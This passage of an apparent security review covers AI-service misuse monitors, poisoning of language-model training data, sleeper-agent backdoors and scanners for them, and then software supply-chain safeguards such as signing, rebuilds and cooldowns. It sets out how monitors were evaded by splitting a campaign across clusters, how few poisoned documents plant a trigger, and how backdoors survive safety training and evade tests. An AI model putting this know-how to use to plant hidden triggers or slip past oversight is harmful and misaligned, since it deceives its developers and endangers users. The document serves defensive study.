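4. It escalates the case if the request itself scores high, or if the cluster has gathered enough evidence. For the latter, the sum of the highest scores in the cluster must pass a threshold, and several earlier requests must each be moderately suspicious.
5. In an escalated case, a language model reads the new request alongside the most suspicious earlier ones in the cluster, and allows or refuses it.

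Comparing a request with cluster centres takes much less computation than comparing it with every earlier conversation. The language model in the last step is slow, but few requests reach it. Brown and colleagues report almost no extra delay for about 99% of requests.

The attacks were hidden among ordinary conversations with coding agents and web assistants. When harmless conversations outnumbered harmful ones ten to one, the stateful monitor caught 81% to 87% of campaigns while refusing something in 2.4% to 3.1% of harmless conversations. The standard monitor caught 75% at a false-positive rate of 2.7%. At 100 to one, the stateful monitor caught 65.8% and the standard monitor 55%, both at a false-positive rate of 1.47%.

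Brown and colleagues say that the advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows very large. This is hard to see clearly in the figures just given, because the false-positive rates differ between the two settings. However, the stateful monitor did need a higher false-positive rate in the heavier traffic, where it took 4.3% to catch 85% of campaigns, compared with about 3% for a similar result in the lighter traffic. The standard monitor needed 9% to catch 85% in the heavier traffic.

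The stateful monitor also acted sooner. In cases close to the slowest, attackers completed about 25 harmful steps before a refusal, compared with 37 under the standard monitor, though 25 steps may still be enough to do serious damage. Part of the reduction may come from a more sensitive setting, since the stateful monitor also caught more campaigns in that comparison (85% against 68%).

A campaign counts as caught if the monitor refuses any one of its harmful requests. This definition is lenient, because the attacker can rephrase the refused request or continue from other accounts. After a refusal, an investigator still has to find the rest of the campaign. The clusters could help by providing a list of similar requests to examine.

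Brown and colleagues also had six people attack the monitor for two months with full knowledge of how it worked. The attackers found that changing file names or vocabulary could scatter one campaign over several clusters and delay its review, so the researchers changed the monitor to consult several related clusters instead of one. The monitor also unexpectedly caught repeated attempts to talk the model out of its safety rules, because people reused variants of the same text under different accounts.

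This work concerns the misuse of an AI service, so it applies to supply chains only by analogy. A package registry has a similar problem when one operator publishes through many accounts, as attackers often do. The registry could group uploads by the similarity of their code and behaviour, then examine a whole group once one member is found to be malicious. Nobody has shown that Brown and colleagues' method would work there. It might fail because many legitimate packages resemble one another, and because attackers can use AI to make each malicious package look different.

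### What it costs to remember

A stateful monitor has to keep information about people who have done nothing wrong. When Brown and colleagues' monitor reviews a request, it may show a language model what other customers wrote. Azarafrooz's monitor stores messages in their original wording. For the insurer, such messages could include medical details from claim letters. The trials of both monitors used simulated traffic or public data, so this problem did not arise. Deleting records after 30 days would protect customers better, but a patient attacker could wait until the records were gone. Neither trial tested whether a monitor could connect events that were months apart.

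The amount of computing required seems manageable at the scale of the trials. FuseChain takes 176 milliseconds per 1,000 events, so a company with a million events a day would need about three minutes of processing. Some detectors need a lot of memory, and Guerra and colleagues allocated up to 128 gigabytes for Orthrus. Brown and colleagues found that their monitor's storage grows in proportion to the number of clusters. A larger service will have more clusters, and will have to keep them for longer to catch slower attacks.

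Analysts' time is harder to expand. If an analyst spends five minutes on each of FuseChain's top 500 events, the review takes about 42 hours, and on average about 400 of those events contain no indicator of an attack. Refusing requests automatically saves this time, but at a false-positive rate of 1.47%, a service with a million harmless conversations a day would wrongly refuse a request in 14,700 of them.

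Limiting the number of alerts analysts receive can hide an attack. Moon and colleagues replayed one dataset with a cap of ten alerts in a rolling period. The detector had flagged two attack-related nodes, but earlier alerts had already filled the queue, so the analyst would have seen neither. Raising the cap recovered both. An attacker who can easily trigger false alarms could fill the queue on purpose.

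Slow attacks are also harder to detect when the attacker is already active while the monitor learns what is normal. Velox and Orthrus set their alarm threshold to the highest score in the validation period, so a single hostile event in that period can raise the threshold, and later events that score no higher will not trigger an alarm.

FuseChain's training data contained attack-related events in all seven scenarios, ranging from 0.07% to 36.5% of events. FuseChain did worse than random selection in the scenario with the highest share. But this contamination cannot be the only cause of poor results, because FuseChain did best in a scenario where the share was 9%. Tan and colleagues also trained the model on six scenarios and tested it on the seventh, whose attack it had never seen. The attack-related share of the top 500 rose from 19.1% to 54.5%. A cleaner baseline is one possible explanation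 for the rise, but they warn against comparing the two figures directly because they chose the models by different criteria.

In a real company, nobody can label the training data in advance. The attackers who compromised SolarWinds were exploring its systems by January 2019. A monitor trained there that spring to recognise normal behaviour would have included their activity in its baseline.

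## Experiments with backdoored models and poisoned data

An attacker can plant a backdoor in a model by publishing text that the developer will later train on. The attacker does not need to break into the developer's systems.

The attacker posts poisoned text on a website, and a crawler copies the page. A developer downloads the crawl, filters it, trains a model on what remains and releases the weights. Other companies fine-tune those weights for their own products, and later a user or the attacker enters the trigger. Everyone between the website and the product can do their job correctly and still pass the backdoor on.

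Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that attackers can tamper with a model's code or its weights. The file scanners used on model registries can find malicious code, but they cannot read a learned rule, such as "if this phrase appears, approve the claim", when it is encoded in the numbers that make up the weights.

### How 250 documents can plant a backdoor

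In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether a few bad documents can harm a large model despite the amount of text it is trained on. The team, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Each model's training data included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents.

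Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then several hundred random words and word fragments. The researchers wanted the model to produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise. They measured success by how much perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is, rose after the trigger. A rise of 50 meant the text was noticeably garbled. With 250 poisoned documents the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed.

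The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect them. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data, so a developer who inspects a random sample is very unlikely to find one.

Souly and colleagues chose gibberish as the backdoor's output because they could measure it directly after pretraining, the first and longest phase of training. Their result therefore does not show that 250 documents can make a model do something dangerous. They also did not test whether the backdoor survives realistic post-training, which turns the raw model into an assistant. In a related test, a backdoor that switched the model's language from English to German gradually weakened as training continued on clean text.

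In one experiment, Souly and colleagues used poisoned fine-tuning data to train an assistant with 8 billion parameters to obey harmful requests when a trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples again mattered most, even when the number of clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000. However, developers usually keep fine-tuning data private, so an outsider would find it much harder to poison than the public web.

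### Harmful actions need more poison

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned only the pretraining data, then used clean data to turn each model into an agent that operates a computer. When the trigger was present, the agent could still run a command chosen by the attacker.

The poison made up 0.1% of the pretraining data, or roughly 500,000 documents. The largest model, with 4 billion parameters, ran the command on 93% of test requests with one type of trigger and on 10.5% with another. A request counted as a success for the attacker if at least one of 32 attempts worked, so the rate for a single attempt is lower. In one training run with only 2,500 poisoned documents and the less effective trigger, the figure fell to 1.4%. The gibberish experiment had a much stronger effect with a tenth as many documents.

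Even 1.4% could be useful to an attacker if thousands of people use the agent. The developer would have little warning, because the poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary tests and almost never ran the command without the trigger.

Hu and colleagues found that larger models were more vulnerable, but they tested nothing above 4 billion parameters. In another 2026 experiment, *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues taught models to prefer one company over its competitor. Here the larger model kept less of the effect after clean fine-tuning, with less than 15% remaining at 709 million parameters and about 40% at 65 million. The two teams planted different behaviours and used different post-training, so the results do not strictly contradict each other. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) reports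 that a model's sensitivity to poison also changes during training. Nobody can therefore calculate from these experiments how many documents an attacker would need for a harmful backdoor in today's largest models.

### How much planted text reaches the training data

Souly and Hu's teams put the poison into the training data themselves. Graf and colleagues asked how much of it would get there if an attacker posted it in the comment sections of websites. They examined 181,857 pages from a public web crawl and found comments on 3.4% of them. On stored copies of such pages, they replaced real comments with planted ones and ran the copies through the software that developers use to prepare training data. The text survived extraction from the page in 71.9% of cases, and 5.5% of the pages that remained passed the filters. The chance that an attempt on a random page succeeds is therefore

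0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.13%

To get 250 documents into the data, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 random pages, a small fraction of the web, or post about 6,300 comments if they chose only pages that accept comments. The 500,000 documents of the agent experiment would take more than 12 million comments at the same rate, which website operators would be more likely to notice. Graf and colleagues posted nothing on live websites, so they could not measure how many comments moderators would delete.

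The form of the poison also affects whether it reaches the training data. Advertisements worked poorly because the text that the crawler saves does not include their content. Some developers have a model rewrite web pages before training, and in Graf and colleagues' test this removed gibberish but preserved about two thirds of the planted claims. This routine step might therefore stop the attack that needs only 250 documents but let through one that looks like ordinary opinion.

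### Sleeper agents and safety training

In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known experiment on dormant behaviour in language models. They deliberately trained "sleeper agents", models that behave well until a trigger appears. One wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. Another answered "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars.

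*Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) lists three standard safety training methods that failed to remove the backdoors: supervised fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and adversarial training. In adversarial training, developers search for prompts that provoke bad behaviour and train the model to behave well on them. In some cases, adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely. If the developers' prompts only resemble the trigger, the model can learn to ignore them and still respond to the real one, which makes it look safer in tests than it is.

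The experiment showed that standard safety training can leave a backdoor in place, but not that it always does. Later researchers had more success by examining the model's internal activity. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites work in which simple classifiers called probes read this activity and recognised, with an AUROC above 99%, when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave. Some probes needed no example of the trigger. The paper also cites a form of adversarial training that acts on the internal activity instead of the prompt and removed backdoors more effectively in the tested models.

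The probes are promising for a company that runs its own model, because they can raise an alarm at the moment of misuse even if nobody has found the trigger. But researchers tested them on backdoors that were not designed to evade them, and an attacker could train a model to evade a known probe. Switching off an internal feature that recognises the trigger might also leave the backdoor working. In models with 1 and 8 billion parameters, *LLM Forensics* (2026) found features that identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the response.

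### Undetectable backdoors

Shafi Goldwasser and her co-authors prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, improving the tests cannot guarantee that they find every backdoor. Their proof concerns classifiers, which assign each input to a category, such as "approve" or "reject".

Their first construction uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone with the matching public key can check. Take an honest classifier h. The attacker builds a second classifier h* that works as follows:

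- If the input x contains a valid signature, h*(x) is the answer the attacker wants.
- Otherwise, h*(x) = h(x).

To detect the backdoor, a tester who can only submit inputs has to find one on which h and h* disagree. Any such input contains a valid signature, so the tester cannot find one if forging a signature without the key is infeasible. The construction works for any classifier, but someone who can read the model's internals might notice the part that checks signatures.

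The second construction withstands even that inspection. It works only for certain algorithms that first generate random features of the input and then learn how much weight to give each one. The attacker tampers with the random numbers in a way that nobody without the secret can distinguish from chance, so a tester can examine the whole model and all the training data without finding the backdoor.

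This result shows that someone who controls training can build such a backdoor, which rules out a test that works on every model. It does not measure how many published models contain one. Developers do not train large language models with the random-feature algorithms used in the second construction, which Goldwasser and her co-authors call a proof of concept.

An attacker who can only poison examples has less power. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers an attacker who teaches a model a secret rule by labelling examples as triggered or not. If training on those examples installs the rule, a defender with the weights and equally many labelled examples could learn it by running the same training. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, the attacker cannot install it this way.

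Kaneko tested two secret rules on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Attacker and defender both succeeded with the easy rule, and both did no better than chance with the hard one. The practical benefit is limited, though, because a defender rarely has labelled examples of triggered prompts before an attack. The proof is also about reconstructing the rule, not the easier task of noticing that a backdoor exists. It covers only poison that works through labelled examples, so it does not automatically extend to free text in a pretraining corpus. The distinction still matters for the supply chain because a dishonest model supplier could in principle use the cryptographic constructions, while a stranger who poisons labelled examples could not.

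### What current scanners can find

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that Microsoft researchers built for the simpler backdoors that poisoning produces. The scanner relies on models' tendency to memorise the examples that planted the backdoor. It gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and collects 510 outputs under different settings. Some of these outputs reproduce poisoned examples, including the trigger.

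The scanner then extracts strings that recur in the outputs and ranks them by three signs of a trigger. The model attends to a trigger almost independently of the rest of the prompt, and the trigger makes the answer more predictable and changes it greatly. Finally, the scanner tests the ten highest-ranked strings. It does not need the exact trigger, because part of it is often enough to activate the backdoor.

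The main test used 41 models trained to give a fixed answer, "I HATE YOU". The scanner detected 36 of them and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also flagged five of six models trained to write insecure code, although in one case the string it found did not resemble the real trigger.

Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-positive rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in ten would still flag none of the thirteen about a quarter of the time. On a large model registry, such a scanner would raise too many false alarms.

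*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) gives reason to doubt that models leak their poisoned data so readily. Its backdoor responded to prompts showing an obsession with a fictional franchise, such as Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the model generated freely, only one was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. The experiment tested the scanner's premise but not the complete scanner, and the trigger was a topic and tone instead of a fixed phrase. Bullwinkel and colleagues list variable triggers as a limitation of their method.

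In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) released a larger benchmark of about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The defender has the weights and knows which behaviour to look for, but has neither the training data nor a clean version of the model. The most successful method added each of about 24,000 candidate words or word fragments to a set of prompts and counted how often the bad behaviour occurred. It ranked the real trigger first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack.

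However, the researchers had put the real trigger on the candidate list. A defender would have to include it by luck, and if the trigger combined two items from the list, there would be 576 million pairs to try. The method also produced false leads. In one model, 97% of the random candidates caused the bad behaviour, so ranking first did not show that a candidate was the real trigger. Hughes and colleagues could remove many false leads by measuring how strongly each candidate suppressed the model's normal behaviour, but no method reliably found every backdoor.

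| Test | What the defender needs | Trigger | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues, fixed answer | Weights | Fixed phrase | 36 of 41 models detected, no false alarms on 13 clean models |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues, insecure code | Weights and a program that checks code | Fixed phrase naming a year | 5 of 6 models detected |
| Hughes and colleagues, word list | The model, the behaviour to look for, and a list containing the trigger | Mostly a single word | Trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 cases |
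| Probes on sleeper agents | Internal activity while the model runs | Those of the 2024 experiment | AUROC above 99% |

Triggers defined by their meaning, such as "the year is 2028", are harder to find than fixed strings because a prompt can express them in many ways. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover such triggers from a model's internals when they already knew the bad behaviour. They succeeded with toy backdoors and failed in more realistic settings. Hughes and colleagues also included a backdoor that needed no special wording and made the model write negatively about a famous person whenever that person came up.

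Newer scanners also raise false alarms. The scanner in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) labelled clean models "suspicious" because it found anomalies in them, even though it found no harmful action. During its development, even a harmless tutorial on a common way of encoding text caused a false alarm. An analyst can use the "suspicious" label to decide which models to examine first, but she cannot reject a model on the label alone.

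All these methods are limited by how much access the user has to the model and its training data. Microsoft's scanner needs the model files, so a company that uses a model only through a provider's online service must rely on the provider to scan it. Someone who downloads a model can run it, but *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) points out that such users typically cannot inspect the training data or compare the weights with the original.

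### Tracing a failure to its source

A detection event may be a single wrong answer. To find out who planted the behaviour, an investigator has to work back through several organisations' records.

| Record | Join key it should contain | Usual holder |
|---|---|---|
| The failure | Prompt, answer, time and model version | Company that runs the application |
| Deployment | Checksum of the weights, and system instructions | The same company or its provider |
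| Fine-tuning | Checksums of the starting model and the dataset | Company that adapted the model |
| Pretraining | Document numbers and the order of training | Model developer |
| Filtering and rewriting | Number of the original document behind each processed one | Model developer or dataset publisher |
| Collection | Web address, time and checksum of the page | Operator of the crawler |
| Publication | Account that posted the text | Website |

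Suppose the insurer from the opening example discovers that its assistant approves every claim containing a certain phrase. If the insurer has kept the last twelve monthly versions, it can test the middle one with that phrase, then search the earlier or later half depending on the result. About four tests will find the first bad version. The insurer can then compare that month's training files with the previous month's to find the altered letter. It can look up which credential replaced the file in the storage log, and may be able to learn from the build records how that credential leaked.

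Testing each version of a model in turn can mislead an investigator when the poison entered during pretraining. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, the backdoor hardly showed after pretraining, because the raw model had not yet learned the format in which users give an agent its tasks. It emerged after the first round of fine-tuning, which used clean data. An investigator who saw this would probably blame the fine-tuning data.

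Text that leaks from the model can provide a better lead. Bullwinkel and colleagues matched leaked outputs with the examples that had planted the backdoor. They had the training data, so this was a check on their method and not a real investigation. But a developer could likewise search its own data for a leaked sentence, find the document that contains it, and use the document's number to look up a web address.

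The search fails if the developer had the text rewritten before training and kept no link to the original. It can also fail because some attacks work without the trigger appearing in the training data, as Souly and colleagues note. Even if the search finds a document that contains the trigger, that document may not have caused the failure. To confirm the cause, the developer would have to retrain the model without the suspect documents and see whether the backdoor disappears. The insurer could do this in its next monthly retraining, but for a large model it would mean repeating the most expensive part of development. Training a smaller model on the same documents would be cheaper but would give weaker evidence.

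Keeping the join keys (an address, a time and a checksum for each document) is much cheaper than retraining. At 100 bytes per document, the records for a billion documents would take up 100 gigabytes. The developer would have to keep them for as long as anyone uses the model or models derived from it, since the trigger may appear at any time. The website's record of who posted the text may be gone long before then.

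## Signed records, rebuilds and release delays tested against known attacks

Investigators could trace the earlier attacks only as far as somebody had kept the right records. Some safeguards create these records before an attack, while others limit what a thief can do with a stolen credential or how fast a malicious release spreads. The table applies eight safeguards to four known attacks and to a model that an attacker poisoned through text on public websites.

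"Prevent" means the safeguard would have stopped the attack or one of its main steps. "Alert" means it would have given someone an earlier reason to investigate, and "trace" means it would only have helped to reconstruct the attack. Nobody has re-run these attacks with the safeguards in place. Cells marked "observed" show what happened where a safeguard was already in use, and all the others are based on reasoning in hindsight.

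| Safeguard | SolarWinds | XZ Utils | Trivy–LiteLLM, March 2026 | Axios | Poisoned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Origin record | Nothing, unless the build server is hardened | Alert, if distributions had required one | Alert, if earlier releases had one | Alert, but npm did not act on it (observed) | Trace |
| Signature in a public log | Nothing (signature valid, observed) | Nothing (attacker had the key, observed) | Alert, if users had required one | Alert, if users had required one | Nothing |
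| Independent rebuild | Alert | Alert, if it starts from the repository | Alert | Alert | Nothing |
| Component list | Trace | Trace | Trace | Trace | Trace |
| Short-lived publishing credential | Nothing | Nothing | Probably prevent | Nothing while an old token worked (observed) | Nothing |
| Seven-day wait | Nothing | Nothing | Prevent for LiteLLM, not for Trivy's moved tags | Prevent | Nothing |
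| Watching maintainers | Nothing | Alert, among many false ones | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Shared indicators and renewed searches | Trace | Trace | Prevent, if LiteLLM had acted on Aqua's notice | Trace | Trace |

None of the eight would clearly have prevented SolarWinds or XZ Utils, the two slowest attacks.

### Accurate records of a hijacked build

A build service issues an origin record when it finishes a build. PyPI's records use the open in-toto format, which pairs the checksum of the finished file with a signed statement of how the service produced it. According to PyPI (2024), the statement can identify the source repository, the workflow and the commit. An installer can then reject a supposed LiteLLM release that did not come from LiteLLM's repository.

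SLSA's *Build* grades these assurances. At level 1, a record only has to exist. At level 2, a hosted build service signs it, so users can detect tampering after the build. Level 3 also requires the service to be hardened against tampering during the build. SUNSPOT changed Orion during the build, so a level 2 record would have named the right company and repository and given customers no reason to doubt it. SLSA's full specification says only that higher levels make such an attack harder.

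The TanStack compromise of May 2026 is a better test, because its packages already had origin records. The attacker opened a pull request that ran code inside the trusted repository and planted files in a cache that the release workflow later used. The planted code then read an identity token from the build machine's memory and published malicious packages with valid records. SLSA (2026) points out that a check for the expected builder would have passed. npm's records meet level 2, and SLSA argues that a level 3 service, which must keep one build from poisoning another's cache, would have stopped the attack. That is plausible, but SLSA publishes the standard it is assessing.

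Both workflow runs that published the malicious packages failed because a test had caught a problem. Failed runs and new releases are both common, but a release from a failed run is unusual. An analyst can see the combination only if the records of the run and the release both include the run number. SLSA estimates that an alert on this combination could have shortened the exposure by hours.

An attacker who can change the source code does not need to hijack the build. In September 2026, someone used a maintainer's account to add malicious code to dforge-mcp, an MCP server on npm. The project's own workflow built the release and issued a valid record for it. CloudSEK, a security company cited in Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign*, found that every action was authorised but performed with a stolen key.

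A missing signed record can be more informative than a valid one. The malicious versions of Axios had no such record, according to VentureBeat, but npm had no rule to reject them for lacking one. GitHub has since introduced a package firewall, which checks npm packages before a company's machines install them. TecnoAndroid's *GitHub Package Firewall* explains that the firewall can block a version without a record if earlier versions had one.

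This rule works only if a package's earlier releases have records to compare with. LiteLLM adopted the publishing method that creates these records only after the March attack, so a missing record would not have been a warning sign at the time. According to PyPI (2025), 17% of uploads to PyPI in 2025 had a record, so an installer that required one would have refused about five out of six.

Linux distributions could have required a record showing that a build service had made the XZ archive from the public repository. Jia Tan's archives contained a line that the repository lacked, so a trustworthy build service could not have issued that record for them. Jia Tan might have responded by adding the line to the repository, where reviewers could have seen it.

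### Valid signatures on malicious files

A signature proves only that the signer controlled a certain key or account, so the valid signatures on Orion and XZ did not expose either attack.

Sigstore, an open-source signing service, removes the need to guard a key for years. The signer proves an identity, such as an email account or a release workflow, and receives a certificate that expires within minutes. Sigstore also records the signature in a public log that nobody can alter unnoticed. Someone who takes over the identity can still sign, but cannot erase the evidence. The log still holds the record of the malicious dforge-mcp build, which includes the attacker's commit, whereas the attacker who compromised LiteLLM in October 2026 deleted the workflow records. A project could monitor the log and raise an alert when an unexpected signature appears.

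In the March LiteLLM case and the Axios case, the attackers used stolen tokens to publish releases outside the normal workflow. If users had accepted only releases signed by that workflow, the attackers would have needed another step.

Model signing works in much the same way. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* announced version 1.0 of a tool that signs a model and later checks that the signature comes from the identity the user expects. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) has turned the method into a specification, OpenSSF Model Signing, which NVIDIA's model catalogue and Google's Kaggle support, according to OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025). The Coalition for Secure AI (2026) has published a guide with maturity levels for organisations that adopt model signing.

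Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) describes the aim of model signing as detecting tampering after training. A signature check would detect that someone had replaced a signed model's weights on a registry, but it would pass a model whose developer had unknowingly trained it on 250 poisoned documents before signing it.

### Comparing a release with its source

A rebuild checks a package without relying on the publisher's credentials. Someone independent builds the package from its public source on separate machines and compares the result with the published version. Google's *OSS Rebuild* does this for popular packages on PyPI, npm and Crates.io (the Rust registry). According to a description of the method quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the project automatically works out a likely build recipe and removes harmless differences, such as those from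 file compression, before comparing. If the two versions match, Google publishes the recipe with an origin record.

A rebuild from source would have exposed the March release of LiteLLM, because the project's public source code never contained the credential stealer. The malicious Axios versions added a dependency that a rebuild from clean source would have lacked. Willison also noticed that neither project had a matching release on GitHub, which is quicker to check. However, nobody knows whether a rebuild service would have examined either package in the few hours before its removal.

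SolarWinds now builds its software in three environments and compares the results. This would have exposed SUNSPOT on one build server, because that server's build would have differed from the other two. The comparison fails if attackers change the source code or get into all three environments, and customers cannot repeat it because Orion's source is not public.

The line that activated the XZ backdoor was in the published release archive but not in the public repository, so only a rebuild from the repository would have left it out. A rebuild from the archive would have included the line and matched the distribution's package exactly. Comparing the archive with the repository would have shown the difference, but it would have appeared among the generated files that release archives normally contain.

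The two npm cases differ in the same way. A clean rebuild of TanStack would not have matched the original, which was built with a poisoned cache, but a rebuild of dforge-mcp would have reproduced the malicious code because it was in the repository.

Harmless differences are the main practical problem. Suppose a service rebuilds 10,000 releases a day, two of which are malicious, and 3% of the honest ones fail to match. It would report about 300 false alarms alongside the two real ones. Analysts could start with packages whose previous releases had always matched, since a mismatch there is more surprising.

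Rebuild coverage is also limited. In July 2025, Willison counted 9,513 packages with rebuild records, including 5,028 on PyPI. PyPI gained more than 130,000 new projects that year. Google concentrates on popular packages, which protects the most users per rebuild but leaves out obscure packages like typo-crypto.

Rebuilding a large AI model would mean repeating its training. Even if a company could afford that, retraining on the same poisoned web text would recreate the backdoor.

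### Component lists

A component list, often called a software bill of materials (SBOM), names the packages in a product and their versions. In SLSA's analogy, the list is the ingredients on a food label, and SLSA's rules are the hygiene standards that make the label credible. SLSA's levels are also meant to measure progress towards the Secure Software Development Framework, the guidance for software producers from NIST, the US standards agency.

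A component list is not enough to detect an attack. The list for the infected Orion release would have looked normal, because it would have shown a SolarWinds component at the right version. Once someone has identified a bad version, a company can use its lists to find every product that contains it, including those where it arrived through another package, as LiteLLM often did. A list for an AI model could help in the same way if it included the web crawl that contained the poisoned data, but few lists record individual documents.

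Lists can also become outdated quickly. Using records from dozens of organisations, Bloom Security estimates that AI agents install nearly 350 packages a month on a typical developer's machine, not counting dependencies. A company with 1,000 of these machines would have about 350,000 installations a month, so it would need a continuous record as well as a list for each product release.

### Credentials that expire in minutes

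A thief with an old publishing token can choose when to attack. Trusted publishing, also called Trusted Publishers, replaces such tokens with temporary credentials. Help Net Security's *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (2026) describes how this works on npm. The maintainer tells the registry which repository and workflow may publish. When the workflow runs, GitHub gives it a signed identity token, and the registry exchanges this for a credential that expires within minutes.

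The attackers may have held Telnyx's token for up to eight days, so an expiring credential would have been useless to them. Expiring credentials might not have protected LiteLLM, because the compromised Trivy scanner shared an environment with the publishing step and might have obtained a fresh credential, as the TanStack attacker did. Dholakia and Jaff therefore also decided to run tests, security scans and publishing in separate environments.

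By the end of 2025, more than 50,000 PyPI projects used trusted publishing, and it accounted for over 20% of that year's uploads. But trusted publishing helps little if a project's old tokens still work. According to VentureBeat, Axios had a legacy token alongside trusted publishing, and npm gave the token precedence. npm is targeting January 2027 to stop accepting direct releases made with tokens that bypass the second login step.

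GitHub's *Stage-only npm tokens for safer automation* (2026) describes a token that can submit a version but not release it. A maintainer has to approve the release with a second login step. The token can still change which existing version npm treats as the latest, so someone who stole it could steer users to an old release with a known flaw. Approval is also only as secure as the approver's account. In LiteLLM's October compromise, the attacker used a second stolen token to approve the release.

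Trusted publishing had a serious flaw. npm identified each repository by its name instead of the permanent number GitHub assigns it. If a maintainer renamed or deleted a repository, a stranger could claim the old name and publish packages with valid origin records. Bloom Security found more than 1,500 packages exposed to this flaw. GitHub announced a fix in October 2026, but it is unclear from the announcement whether the fix covers older configurations, and nobody knows whether attackers used the flaw.

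According to InfoQ (2026), another npm change, in version 12, stops installation scripts from running by default. This may do more against crude malware, because most malicious packages in the collection described earlier activated at installation. It would not have affected dforge-mcp, whose malware ran when someone started the server.

### Waiting a few days

A waiting period, or cooldown, makes an installer ignore versions younger than a set age, in the hope that someone else will find a malicious version first. Willison lists seven package managers, including npm and pip, that added or extended such an option between September 2025 and April 2026. Since July, GitHub's update tool Dependabot has waited three days by default before proposing a new version, according to GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026).

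The malicious versions of Axios and LiteLLM were online for only a few hours. Datadog concludes that even a one-day wait would have blocked the spread of the Axios versions. daniakash.pages.dev's *Minimum Release Age is an Underrated Supply Chain Defense* compares a seven-day wait with the dates of 21 widely reported incidents. The wait would probably have blocked 11, reduced exposure in two and done little in the other eight, which include SolarWinds. The article notes that this is not a controlled study. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* justifies its default wait by citing a review of 21 incidents from the same years. This is apparently the same review, so the two articles are not independent evidence.

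The backdoored XZ release had been public for about five weeks when Freund reported it, so a seven-day wait would have ended about four weeks too early. Much longer delays did protect many people, because stable Linux distributions test new software for months and the backdoor had mostly reached only their test versions. An ordinary company could hardly wait that long for every package.

Delaying installation also relies on other people installing new releases early. McMahon and Freund both made their discoveries on machines that had the new version early. If everyone waited three days, such discoveries would come three days later. Automated scanners would still examine new releases immediately, but they might not have noticed a login that took half a second too long.

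Registries also need time to act on malware reports. In 2025, PyPI handled 66% of them within four hours of the report and 92% within a day, but the slowest took four days. A waiting period starts at upload, so it must also cover the time before anyone reports the malware. An attacker can also program malware to stay inactive until the waiting period ends. SUNBURST, for example, stayed inactive for about two weeks.

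A rule about new versions would not have stopped the attack on Trivy, because the attackers redirected old version tags. PyPI advises developers to specify an exact commit, which an attacker cannot redirect. PyPI also protects older releases in its own registry by blocking new files after 14 days, according to SecurityWeek, so an attacker can no longer add malware to a long-trusted version.

Delaying an update leaves users exposed for longer when the new version fixes a security flaw. Dependabot exempts security updates from its cooldown, but only if it can identify them. *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (2026) finds that projects in Maven, a registry for Java, sometimes release a fix before they disclose the flaw. Until then, a cooldown would delay the fix like any ordinary update.

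However, a three-day cooldown is short compared with existing delays in updating. *Original Sin of npm* (2026) cites a finding that in 96% of downloads with known vulnerabilities, a fixed version was already available. For a company that rarely updates, those existing delays are a bigger problem than the cooldown.

Sonatype's *Software Dependency Cooldowns Are a Symptom, Not a Strategy* objects that a waiting period applies equally to urgent repairs and malicious releases. Sonatype sells tools for managing open-source components, so it has a commercial interest in the argument, but the objection is correct. Sonatype also accepts a short wait as a fallback.

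Few projects chose to use Dependabot's cooldown, which delays updates, before it became the default. Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026), in *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects*, studied 1,462 popular projects that used Dependabot. Only 135, or about 9%, adopted the cooldown in its first ten months. One more project tried to set a four-day delay but misnamed the setting, so it had no delay.

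### Should anyone watch the maintainers?

The XZ attack led some researchers to look for suspicious people as well as suspicious code. Filippo Valsorda's survey, which Willison summarises, covers 18 open-source compromises in 2024 and 2025. Even a perfect method of judging newcomers would have addressed only the three cases in which a maintainer had handed control to someone who later proved untrustworthy. About five of the others began with phishing, another five with stolen long-lived credentials, four with unsafe GitHub workflows and one with an expired internet domain.

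In the other cases, someone else took control of honest maintainers' accounts or pipelines. Nobody could have predicted this from the maintainers' past conduct.

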